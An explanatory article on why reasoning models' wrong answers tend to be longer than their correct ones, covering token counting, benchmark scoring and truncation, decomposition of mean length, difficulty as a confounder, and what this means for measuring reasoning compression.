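# Why reasoning models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones, and how this complicates measuring compression

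## How the output of a reasoning model is counted and scored

Reasoning models, language models that write out long working before they answer, tend to write more when they get a hard question wrong than when they get it right. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues tested a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. Its correct responses averaged 7,462 tokens (short pieces of text) and its wrong responses 14,269. Most of the models in *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning, also tend to write more when they are wrong, as does Anthropic's far stronger Claude Opus 4.6 in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026).

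### From question to answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A model without reasoning training usually starts on its answer at once. A reasoning model first generates its working, then states an answer. In the working, it breaks the problem down, tries an approach, checks it and perhaps drops it for another. A response is everything the model generates in one attempt at one question, including both the working and the answer.

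Anyone can read the reasoning of open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which appears between two markers before the answer. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, but developers can see how many tokens it used and, for models that support it, a summary. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In the guide's sample record, reasoning takes up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens.

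A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 75 English words to 100 tokens, so the two AIME averages are roughly 5,600 and 10,700 words, though mathematical notation won't follow the rule closely. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, counts every response with a single tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The problem mostly disappears when researchers compare a model with a retrained version of itself, because retraining normally doesn't change the tokenizer.

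OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and it bills the hidden reasoning as output. At the output price, a response of 14,269 tokens costs about 71 cents and one of 7,462 tokens costs about 37 cents.

Tokens also take time, because the model generates them one after another. In June the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported averages ranging from 1.5 minutes per task for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum effort setting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Sonnet but averaged 6.4 minutes, because Sonnet used more tokens.

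This is why researchers are interested in compression, which means training or prompting a model to reason in fewer tokens while keeping its accuracy. Some of the reasoning does seem to be unnecessary. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured where the correct answer first appears in the working of four large reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. On average, it appeared 57.5% to 65.3% of the way through, depending on the model. They class the rest as redundant, and most of it is the model re-checking an answer it already had.

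### Running a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) use a fairly typical procedure for competition mathematics in *MathArena*. They generate four responses to each question and prompt the model to put its final answer in a box. A program converts each boxed answer into a symbolic expression and tests whether it equals the reference answer, so equivalent ways of writing the same number all pass. A second language model also marks the answer, and a person checks it if the two verdicts differ. Each response is marked right or wrong, with no credit for the working.

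Accuracy is the share of responses that are correct. Papers often call it pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Evaluators take several samples per question because generation is random. The software usually draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different responses. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. At zero the software always picks that token, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets 0.6 as the default for reasoning models. Averaging over repeated samples makes the score less variable, which is especially important for a benchmark as small as AIME, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of an accuracy p over N answers as p(1 − p)/N. For a model at 50% on 30 questions with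 four responses each, that gives a standard error of about 4.6 points. Cheng and colleagues drew 64 responses per question on the 2025 AIME and eight on their other benchmarks. Fatemi and colleagues based their AIME averages on 72 correct and 168 wrong responses, or eight per question.

Every evaluation also has a token limit, the maximum number of tokens a response may use. When a response reaches the limit, the software stops generating, even mid-solution, leaving a truncated response. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) illustrates this with three responses by Qwen3-8B to a question asking for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The correct answer is 97.

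The correct response narrowed the candidates with a standard fact about remainders, tested them and reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. The wrong one began with the same fact but made a division error, taking the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 to be 13 when it is 33. It therefore rejected 97, tried larger primes and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The last response tried small primes one by one and was still working on 43 when it hit the 4,096-token limit.

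An unfinished response is usually scored as wrong because it has no final answer to mark, although nobody knows how it would have ended. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), an evaluation on legal documents, gives no credit to responses cut off at 32,768 tokens and keeps them in the denominator. *GlyphBench* (2026) lets a truncated response count as correct if its text already contains an answer that the marking program can extract. Jiang and colleagues record only that the response had not finished by the limit, rather than marking it wrong. They borrow this method from survival analysis, the statistics of medical trials that end before every patient's outcome is known.

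The convention can outweigh every other influence on a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and changed only the token limit. At eight tokens, every response was truncated and accuracy was 0.08%, or one correct answer. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were truncated and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were truncated and accuracy was 93.18%.

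A tight token limit does more harm when a model reasons, because the reasoning comes before the answer and can use up the whole limit. In a separate run with reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Verma found that the average response contained 256 tokens of reasoning and no answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. In an earlier book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma advises checking how often responses hit the limit before trusting any accuracy figure.

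Limits in research on reasoning are much higher than these, but they vary. Cheng and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens in their main comparison. Artificial Analysis allows each reasoning model the maximum its developer discloses.

### Accuracy beside mean length

Accuracy doesn't measure how much text a model used to reach its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles about keeping track of changing facts. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 76% and 75%, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini averaged 14,416.

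Papers on compression therefore print a second number next to accuracy. Nearly always it is the mean output length, the average number of tokens over all responses, right and wrong together. Cheng and colleagues set out their results this way. Some of their figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before and after their compression training, are these:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean length before | Mean length after | Change in length |
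|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.7% | 36.2% | 11,007 | 7,150 | −35% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics, easier) | 92.6% | 90.4% | 3,832 | 1,568 | −59% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 91.6% | 88.1% | 1,842 | 450 | −76% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 46.6% | 47.2% | 6,508 | 4,604 | −29% |

Cheng and colleagues then summarise the table by averaging the percentage changes on seven benchmarks. For this model, the averages are 46.32% fewer tokens and 1.84% lower accuracy. The accuracy figure is a relative change, not a loss of 1.84 percentage points. Across this model and a smaller one, they describe the outputs as roughly 50% shorter, with a 2% drop in accuracy. Other papers report their results in a similar form, such as the same accuracy with 40% fewer tokens.

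The format was still in use in November 2026. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, compared their method with an existing one that also penalises length. They drew 16 responses to each of 1,379 questions. Accuracy was 62.07% under both methods, but the mean response length was 3.13% lower under theirs, at 6,963 tokens compared with 7,188. Unusually, they state explicitly that this mean includes correct, incorrect and truncated responses.

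They also started from the same small DeepSeek model that Fatemi and colleagues tested, and the 2024 AIME was one of their six benchmarks. Both the model and the benchmark are far behind the frontier. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that leading models' training data had included the 2024 problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) have since replaced the competition problems in MathArena's active suite with research mathematics, because the competition problems had become too easy for models. Compression research still uses small open models at least partly because of cost. Cheng and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows that the 2025 AIME is still hard for models of that size.

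### Splitting the mean in two

The mean output length blends two groups of responses, and simple bookkeeping separates them. Suppose an evaluation produces N responses, of which K are correct. Let C be the correct length, the average number of tokens over the correct responses only, and W the wrong length, the average over the wrong responses only. The correct responses then contain K × C tokens in all and the wrong ones (N − K) × W. Adding the two totals and dividing by N gives the mean output length M. With a for the accuracy, K/N, the result is

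M = aC + (1 − a)W

In an invented example, a model gives ten responses. Six are correct and average 4,000 tokens, and four are wrong and average 9,000. The correct responses total 24,000 tokens and the wrong ones 36,000, so the mean over all ten is 60,000 / 10 = 6,000. The formula gives the same result: 0.6 × 4,000 + 0.4 × 9,000 = 6,000. The mean can be 6,000 even if no response is close to that length.

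The equation can also be written as M = C + (1 − a)(W − C), where W − C is the length gap. The mean is then the correct length plus the failure rate times the gap, or 4,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 in the example.

For the DeepSeek model on the 2024 AIME, the accuracy a is 72/240, or 0.3. Fatemi and colleagues report averages of 7,462 tokens for correct responses and 14,269 for wrong ones, which give a mean M of about 12,227. The mean is much closer to the wrong-response average because seven in ten responses were wrong, and those responses account for 82% of all the tokens generated. Most compression tables provide only the accuracy and the mean, and a reader can't recover the two averages from these because one equation doesn't determine two unknowns.

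The identity is exact only if C and W are averages over individual responses. It fails if someone averages the correct responses within each question and then averages across questions, because a question with one correct response would then count as much as a question with sixteen. Truncated responses also need to be classified consistently. If the evaluator scores them as wrong, they count toward W at exactly the token limit, however long they would have run. The identity holds for each benchmark separately, or for all the responses pooled, but not in general for figures averaged across benchmarks, such as the seven-benchmark percentages of Cheng and colleagues.

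## How much longer wrong answers are, and where the pattern reverses

Several research groups have measured C and W directly, and on most benchmarks reasoning models' wrong responses were 1.3 to 3.3 times as long as their correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, of which the AIME averages are only a part. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) uses ten responses per question from two small models, on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger collection that contains MATH500. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) covers mainly factual questions. *KAIO* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 17 models on 44 hard mathematics problems in Korean, and two of those models wrote more when they were right.

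The table below compares the token counts. The R1-Distill models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger DeepSeek-R1. Luo, Tan and colleagues made DeepScaleR by training the smallest of these further on about 40,000 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B are mid-sized reasoning models from Alibaba. A dash marks a number that the researchers do not give beside their averages.

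| Measured by | Model | Benchmark | Responses, right / wrong | Token limit | C | W | W / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatemi and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 72 / 168 | – | 7,462 | 14,269 | 1.9 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH500 | 3,314 / 686 | – | 3,518 | 11,519 | 3.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MMLU-STEM (science, multiple choice) | 9,756 / 14,388 | – | 1,577 | 3,431 | 2.2 |
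| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 64 / 56 | – | 6,953 | 14,576 | 2.1 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1,858 / 142 | – | 3,204 | 10,436 | 3.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU-STEM | 6,121 / 5,951 | – | 818 | 1,377 | 1.7 |
| Su and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 10 per question | 8K | 2,907 | 6,521 | 2.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 10 per question | 8K | 667 | 842 | 1.3 |
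| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH | 10 per question | 8K | 2,460 | 6,106 | 2.5 |
| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GSM8K | 10 per question | 8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | 2.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | CommonsenseQA | – | – | 503 | 1,227 | 2.4 |
| | QwQ-32B | CommonsenseQA | – | – | 453 | 1,356 | 3.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | – | – | 644 | 888 | 1.4 |
| | QwQ-32B | GSM8K | – | – | 914 | 2,111 | 2.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | GSM8K | – | – | 147 | 144 | 1.0 |
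| Son and colleagues | GPT-5 | KAIO | 132 in all | – | 8,807 | 5,532 | 0.6 |
| | Qwen3-32B | KAIO | 132 in all | – | 10,931 | 6,570 | 0.6 |

For both of the small Qwen models that Fatemi and colleagues tested, the ratio of wrong to right response length is larger on MATH500 than on the much harder AIME. Correct responses are less than half as long on MATH500 as on AIME, but wrong responses are only 19% and 28% shorter. An easier benchmark also has fewer wrong responses, so a high ratio doesn't mean that they dominate the mean length. On MATH500, 17% of the 1.5B model's responses are wrong, and they account for 40% of the tokens, about half their share on AIME.

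*FastCuRL* (2025), a paper on training the same 1.5B model in stages, gives average lengths of 21,859 for correct responses and 52,629 for wrong ones, a ratio of 2.4. These are almost certainly in characters, since they are three to four times the token counts above. The average over all responses is 43,176, which implies an accuracy of 31%. Accuracy in Fatemi and colleagues' AIME sample was 30%, so *FastCuRL* probably used the same benchmark and found a slightly wider gap.

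The ratio also depends on the limit on response length. On MATH500, Fatemi and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's failures averaged 11,519 tokens. Su and colleagues stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens, so none of their failures could be that long. Their ratio for the same model on similar problems is 2.2 instead of 3.3.

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, gives the least consistent results. Yang and colleagues report that wrong responses were 34% longer on average across five models, but nearly all of that difference comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The three distilled models they tested wrote only 142 to 151 tokens whether they were right or wrong, which leaves little room for a gap. Su and colleagues, using a different prompt and a smaller model, got longer responses, and the wrong ones were 1.3 times as long as the right ones. For DeepScaleR, which was trained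 from that same small model, they were 2.2 times as long. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much a particular model writes, even on a single benchmark.

### Beyond mathematics

The pattern isn't peculiar to calculation. Yang and colleagues gave five reasoning models the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Each question had one true option and up to six false ones, and the prompt asked for nothing but the letter of the answer. All five models wrote more before choosing a wrong letter:

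| Model | How much longer wrong responses were |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 136.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 115.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 is by far the largest of these models and has the smallest gap, but the same paper's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, are evidence against the gap shrinking with scale. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses to those questions were 144% longer than its correct ones, the second-largest gap of the five models, whose average was 108.5%. Responses on CommonsenseQA are short, at roughly 450 to 1,350 tokens, so a wrong answer there uses far fewer tokens than one on AIME even when the percentage gap is larger.

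The medical evidence is much thinner. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions in the format of the US medical licensing exam. Its reasoning averaged 3,648 characters on the 93 questions it answered correctly and 8,118 on the seven it got wrong. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032), and the researchers propose 5,000 characters as a threshold for trusting an answer. But seven failures are too few to set a threshold, because one or two very long responses could account for much of the difference.

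*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li et al., 2026) tests theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe. Its hardest benchmark, HiToM, has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs about beliefs, nested up to four levels deep. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, especially on the most deeply nested questions. On ToMATO, where questions go only two levels deep, the lengths of right and wrong responses overlap more.

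The HiToM errors may include many truncated responses, because Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. They also found that making Qwen3-8B stop thinking at 1,500 tokens and answer raised its HiToM accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if many of its ordinary responses never reached an answer. The HiToM pattern is consistent with the others, but it is weak evidence that the model would have written more on these questions without a limit.

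### Models without reasoning training

Fatemi and colleagues included two models that answer without long reasoning: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, and Microsoft's Phi-4. These models' wrong responses are also longer than their right ones, but by hundreds of tokens rather than the thousands seen in the reasoning models.

| Model | Reasoning model? | MATH500: W − C | MATH500: W / C | AIME 2024: W − C | AIME 2024: W / C |
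|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 8,001 | 3.3 | 6,807 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 7,232 | 3.3 | 7,623 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | No | 338 | 1.7 | 210 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | No | 578 | 2.1 | 401 | 1.4 |

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports no discernible correlation between length and accuracy in non-reasoning models. The result is based on 256 responses per question from five such models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, on two mathematics benchmarks, a science benchmark and a coding benchmark. The gap in length between wrong and right answers was close to zero everywhere except for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, though whether the gap in these models counts as small depends on the unit. Reasoning models, with 100 responses per question, had a clear gap.

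Fatemi and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that brevity and accuracy are correlated in both kinds of model. The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues report the gap in tokens, and a 300-token difference looks negligible on a scale that also has to fit the reasoning models. They also compare right and wrong responses to the same question, which removes the differences between questions that remain in Fatemi and colleagues' pooled averages.

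Percentage compression depends on relative differences in length, so wrong answers may distort it for non-reasoning models too. Phi-4's correct responses on MATH500 average 529 tokens. A fifth of its responses are wrong, and including them raises the mean to 645, an increase of only 116 tokens but 22%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the increase is smaller in percentage terms, at 16%, because only 7% of its responses are wrong.

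Phi-4's correct and wrong responses on MMLU-STEM average 383 and 406 tokens, but this small gap may be unreliable. The model scored only 24% on these four-option questions, about what guessing would give, yet it scored 80% on MATH500. Most likely the marking program failed to recognize many correct answers. If so, many of the responses marked wrong were correct, and the two averages would be close whatever the real gap was.

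### Where right answers are longer

KAIO is the clearest reversal in the table. Son and colleagues collected 331 problems from mathematics contests and olympiad-preparation sites. They tested strong models of the previous generation, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B, on these problems and kept the 44 that were consistently hard for those models. They then ran each of the 17 newer models three times on all 44, for 132 responses per model.

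GPT-5, which scored highest at 62.8%, wrote longer responses when it was right, averaging 8,807 tokens compared with 5,532 when it was wrong (a difference of 0.59 standard deviations). Qwen3-32B, which scored below 15%, had a larger gap, averaging 10,931 tokens when right and 6,570 when wrong (1.27 standard deviations). Son and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference for most of the other models.

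Testing 17 models at a 5% significance level should produce about one false alarm. Neither of these results looks like one, since the p-values are 0.0012 and 0.0001 and both would survive a standard correction for 17 tests. The p-values are probably somewhat too small, though. Three attempts at one problem tend to resemble each other, so the test overstates the evidence if it treats all 132 responses as independent. This is a bigger worry for Qwen3-32B, whose fewer than 20 correct responses could come from as few as seven problems. If those problems happened to need long calculations, that alone would raise the average length of its correct responses. GPT-5's result is more reliable because it had about 83 correct responses and 49 wrong ones.

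The null results also don't rule out a moderate gap in the usual direction for some of those models. A test on 132 responses reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the difference must be even larger when a model answers few problems correctly. Still, nothing in KAIO resembles the consistent doubling and tripling in the other studies.

The way Son and colleagues chose the problems probably explains part of this. An ordinary benchmark contains many questions that a model can answer quickly, which add many short responses to the correct group. The KAIO filter removed most of these questions. The remaining problems usually take a lot of work to answer correctly, so C is high.

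That explains GPT-5's long successes but not its short failures. AIME is also hard for the small Qwen models, and their failures there are twice as long as their successes. For W to fall below C, a good share of GPT-5's failures must have ended early. Son and colleagues don't report what those failures contained. The simplest guess is that the model found a plausible but wrong route to an answer and stopped, without doing the work it did in its correct responses.

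### Failures that end early

A failing response can be short because the model takes an invalid shortcut, guesses, or declares a problem infeasible after a few lines. An evaluator normally marks all of these wrong, and each of them lowers W.

Su and colleagues found some evidence of this even in models whose failures are usually long. They ranked the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest and calculated the accuracy at each rank. The shortest responses were the most accurate only for DeepScaleR on MATH. On GSM8K, that model's second-shortest responses did best. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the best rank was the second-shortest on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. Beyond the best rank, accuracy fell as length increased, so very short failures exist but long ones outnumber them.

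Su and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B failed every time on two groups of MATH questions, those that DeepScaleR solved at least once and those that DeepScaleR never solved. R1-Distill wrote an average of 7,387 tokens on the first group but 6,500 on the second, which is presumably harder. They call this underthinking, meaning that the model sometimes reasons less than a question needs when the question is beyond its ability.

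The drop is only 12%, and another comparison in the same data goes the other way. DeepScaleR's failures were shorter on questions that R1-Distill could sometimes solve (5,240 tokens) than on questions that neither could (5,846). Some of the short "failures" on unsolved questions may also be due to errors in the benchmark. If the reference answer is wrong, a model can solve the question quickly and correctly and still be marked wrong every time. Early stopping is therefore a real but minor factor for these two models, at least on MATH.

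By a rough calculation from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average lengths on AIME, if some of its failures were replaced by responses that gave up after 1,000 tokens, the gap would close once these made up about 51% of failures. Beyond that point, correct responses would be longer on average. A benchmark can therefore show no gap even when half of a model's failures are very long, because W averages over quite different kinds of response.

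Training can change when a model stops reasoning. Yang and colleagues wanted models to admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer. They first trained models to imitate examples of reasoning, written by GPT-4, that consider a few candidate answers and then either confirm one or end with a sentence such as "Sorry, I don't know". They then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A correct answer received 1, an admission of ignorance −0.5 and a wrong answer −1.

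On 3,000 factual questions, the gap almost disappeared:

| Model | C before | W before | C after | W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 421 | 561 | 442 | 458 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 362 | 484 | 429 | 440 |
| Qwen3-8B | 477 | 826 | 414 | 430 |

The questions were the same before and after training, so their difficulty can't by itself determine how much longer a model's wrong answers are. Imitation alone cut Qwen3-8B's wrong responses from 826 tokens to 485. Part of the later change may come from models declining questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly, since R1-Distill-Llama-8B ended up declining about 30% of the time. The share of questions it answered correctly also rose from 28.1% to 40.7%, so the training did more than teach it to decline.

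### When to expect the usual pattern

Wrong answers should be longer than right ones when a model that hasn't found a satisfactory answer keeps working. This requires a token limit high enough to let it continue, a problem that leaves more to try or check, and a model that doesn't tend to settle for a guess or refuse early. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty also helps, because its easier questions keep the length of correct answers down. When enough of these conditions change, the gap shrinks, as with the distilled models on GSM8K, or reverses, as with GPT-5 on KAIO.

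The direction of the difference doesn't seem to be fixed for a given model. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 433 questions from electrical and computer engineering exams, each in Persian and English. All four took longer over their wrong answers than their correct ones, which for GPT-5 is the reverse of its result on KAIO.

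The comparison is loose because the exam study measured seconds rather than tokens, and its timings include delays from the platform and from retrieving documents. Questions with figures also took much longer, with Grok 4's median at 133.6 seconds on those and 17.4 on text-only questions. If the models also make more mistakes on figures, that would contribute to the difference. But the exam is an ordinary test with easy and hard questions, while KAIO is filtered to hard ones, which fits the explanation above.

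Most of the token counts come from open models released in early 2025 or before, many with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the large ratios come from mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 were near the frontier when researchers tested them, but both have since fallen well behind it. Claude Opus 4.6 is more recent and also tends to write more when it is wrong, but that result comes from turning computer science theory into formal, machine-checkable statements, which is a different kind of task from answering benchmark questions. None of these studies measured GPT-6 Astra or its current competitors. It is reasonable to expect long wrong answers from those models on a broad benchmark. On problems chosen to defeat them, GPT-5's results are a good reason to measure C and W before assuming which is larger.

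## Harder questions produce both longer and wronger answers

When a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, its wrong answers can be longer on average than its right ones even if failing has no effect on length. Hard questions require more reasoning, and models get them wrong more often, so most of the wrong answers come from hard questions and most of the right ones from easy questions. Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of length and error that makes the two correlate.

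### A gap that no single question has

Take an invented benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The model gets 90% of its responses right on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. Its length depends only on the kind of question. For 100 responses to each kind, the counts are:

| Questions | Right responses | Wrong responses | Length of every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 2,000 tokens |
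| Hard | 20 | 80 | 10,000 tokens |

The two averages are then

C = (90 × 2,000 + 20 × 10,000) / 110 ≈ 3,455

W = (10 × 2,000 + 80 × 10,000) / 90 ≈ 9,111

Across all questions, wrong responses are on average 2.6 times as long as right ones, even though right and wrong responses to the same question are equally long. That ratio is well within the range researchers have measured on real benchmarks.

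Real questions can also have gaps of their own, and a formula separates the two contributions. Suppose the evaluator draws the same number of responses to each question. Let p be the model's accuracy on one question, L its mean length on that question, and g the question's own gap (wrong length minus correct length). With a for accuracy on the whole benchmark,

W − C = [mean of p(1 − p)g − Cov(p, L)] / [a(1 − a)]

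The first term combines the gaps within questions. The second is the covariance between accuracy and length across questions. It is negative when questions with low accuracy have long responses, so subtracting it widens the gap. In the example, g is zero and the covariance is −1,400, so dividing 1,400 by a(1 − a), which is 0.2475, gives the whole gap of 5,657 tokens. If all questions were equally hard for the model, the covariance would be zero and only the gaps within questions would remain.

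### Length rises with difficulty, up to a point

*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) tested models on a puzzle of adjustable size. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini used more reasoning tokens roughly in line with the puzzle's size, although o3-mini's pattern was less regular on closer examination. *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) sorted the 4,428 olympiad-level problems of the Omni-MATH benchmark into four difficulty tiers. On average, o3-mini and the older o1-mini both used more tokens on the harder tiers, and their accuracy generally fell.

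These averages include wrong responses, so they could rise simply because models fail more often on harder questions and failures are long. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only correct responses. They took the MATH questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly in all ten attempts and split them by whether R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had also done so. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions where both models were always right and 2,833 on those where R1-Distill failed at least once. With the models' roles reversed, R1-Distill's average rose from 2,323 to 3,126. On GSM8K the increase was smaller for DeepScaleR and absent for R1-Distill.

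Responses don't consistently get longer with difficulty once questions are beyond a model's ability. R1-Distill wrote less on the MATH questions that neither model ever solved than on those DeepScaleR could sometimes solve. Similarly, on GSM8K, DeepScaleR wrote 2,752 tokens on questions that both models always failed and 3,827 on questions that only DeepScaleR always failed. In three of the four model-benchmark pairs, the longest responses were to questions the model sometimes solved, rather than those it never solved. Response lengths on the never-solved questions were scattered across the whole range.

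Some of this may be due to the token limit. On the MATH questions a model never solved, responses averaged between 5,200 and 7,400 tokens, and the limit was about 8,000, so harder questions had little room to produce longer responses. Still, the scatter suggests these models often don't recognize when a question is too hard for them. If so, difficulty creates a length gap mainly between questions a model finds easy and questions it struggles with, and making the hardest questions even harder wouldn't widen the gap much.

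### The same question, asked many times

A rough way to control for difficulty is to compare questions that look about equally hard. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over very long inputs, does this by comparing inputs of the same length. Wrong answers still tended to have longer reasoning, and the paper suggests that remaining differences in difficulty could be part of the reason.

Ballon and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct answer changes with reasoning length when difficulty tier and branch of mathematics are held constant. Each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. But each tier covers about a quarter of the benchmark's difficulty range, so problems within a tier can still differ widely in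 difficulty. The ratings also may not match how hard a problem is for a particular model. With only one response per problem, the regression can't distinguish an unusually long attempt from a typical attempt at a problem that always takes many tokens.

If a model answers the same question several times, its right and wrong answers can be compared with difficulty held constant. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) took 150 mathematics problems, 30 from each of five benchmarks including AIME and MATH, and drew ten responses to each from the two small R1-Distill-Qwen models. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in some samples and wrongly in others. For each of these, they subtracted the average length of the right responses from that of the wrong ones. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5B model and 5,910 for the 7B model.

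So a large gap remains when difficulty can't vary, but the averages don't show how consistent it is across problems. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding on the 2025 AIME that the longer response was more likely to be the wrong one in 72% of the problems with both right and wrong responses. This is a small sample, since the competition has only 30 problems.

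Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested a wider range of models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Ten models each gave 16 responses to each of 300 competition problems and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. For every response, the researchers subtracted the average response length for that question from the response's length, and the average accuracy for that question from the response's score (1 or 0). They then correlated the two differences. This correlation shows whether a response that is long *for its question* is also less likely than usual to be right.

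For most of the models, longer answers tended to be less accurate on both the mathematics and the science questions. In mathematics, this correlation was most consistent on the three hardest of six difficulty levels. Results were mixed on easier problems, where longer answers from some DeepSeek models were occasionally more accurate. For Claude 3.7, the correlation was not significant across all the science questions, but it was on the hard graduate-level ones.

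Temperature may still be a confounder in this design. Feng and colleagues spread most models' 16 responses over four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0. If a higher temperature makes responses both longer and less accurate, it would create a correlation between length and error within each question. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Yi and colleagues used a single temperature and still found a large gap.

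The relationship between length and accuracy also isn't linear. When Su and colleagues ranked responses by length, accuracy usually rose a little before it fell. For DeepScaleR, the shortest response was already correct on more than 80% of questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found a similar rise and fall for DeepSeek-R1 on several individual AIME problems.

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined which difficulty levels produce this curve. They drew 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH500, and measured each response's length in standard deviations from the average length of correct responses to the same question. On questions a model got right more than 25% and at most 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average correct length or slightly below it and dropped on both sides. On easier questions accuracy stayed high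 at nearly every length, and on harder ones it stayed low. Two Gemma models and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave broadly similar but less consistent results.

In the multiplication tests in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, DeepSeek-R1 was always right on numbers of up to six digits, however long it reasoned, and almost always wrong on numbers of more than twelve.

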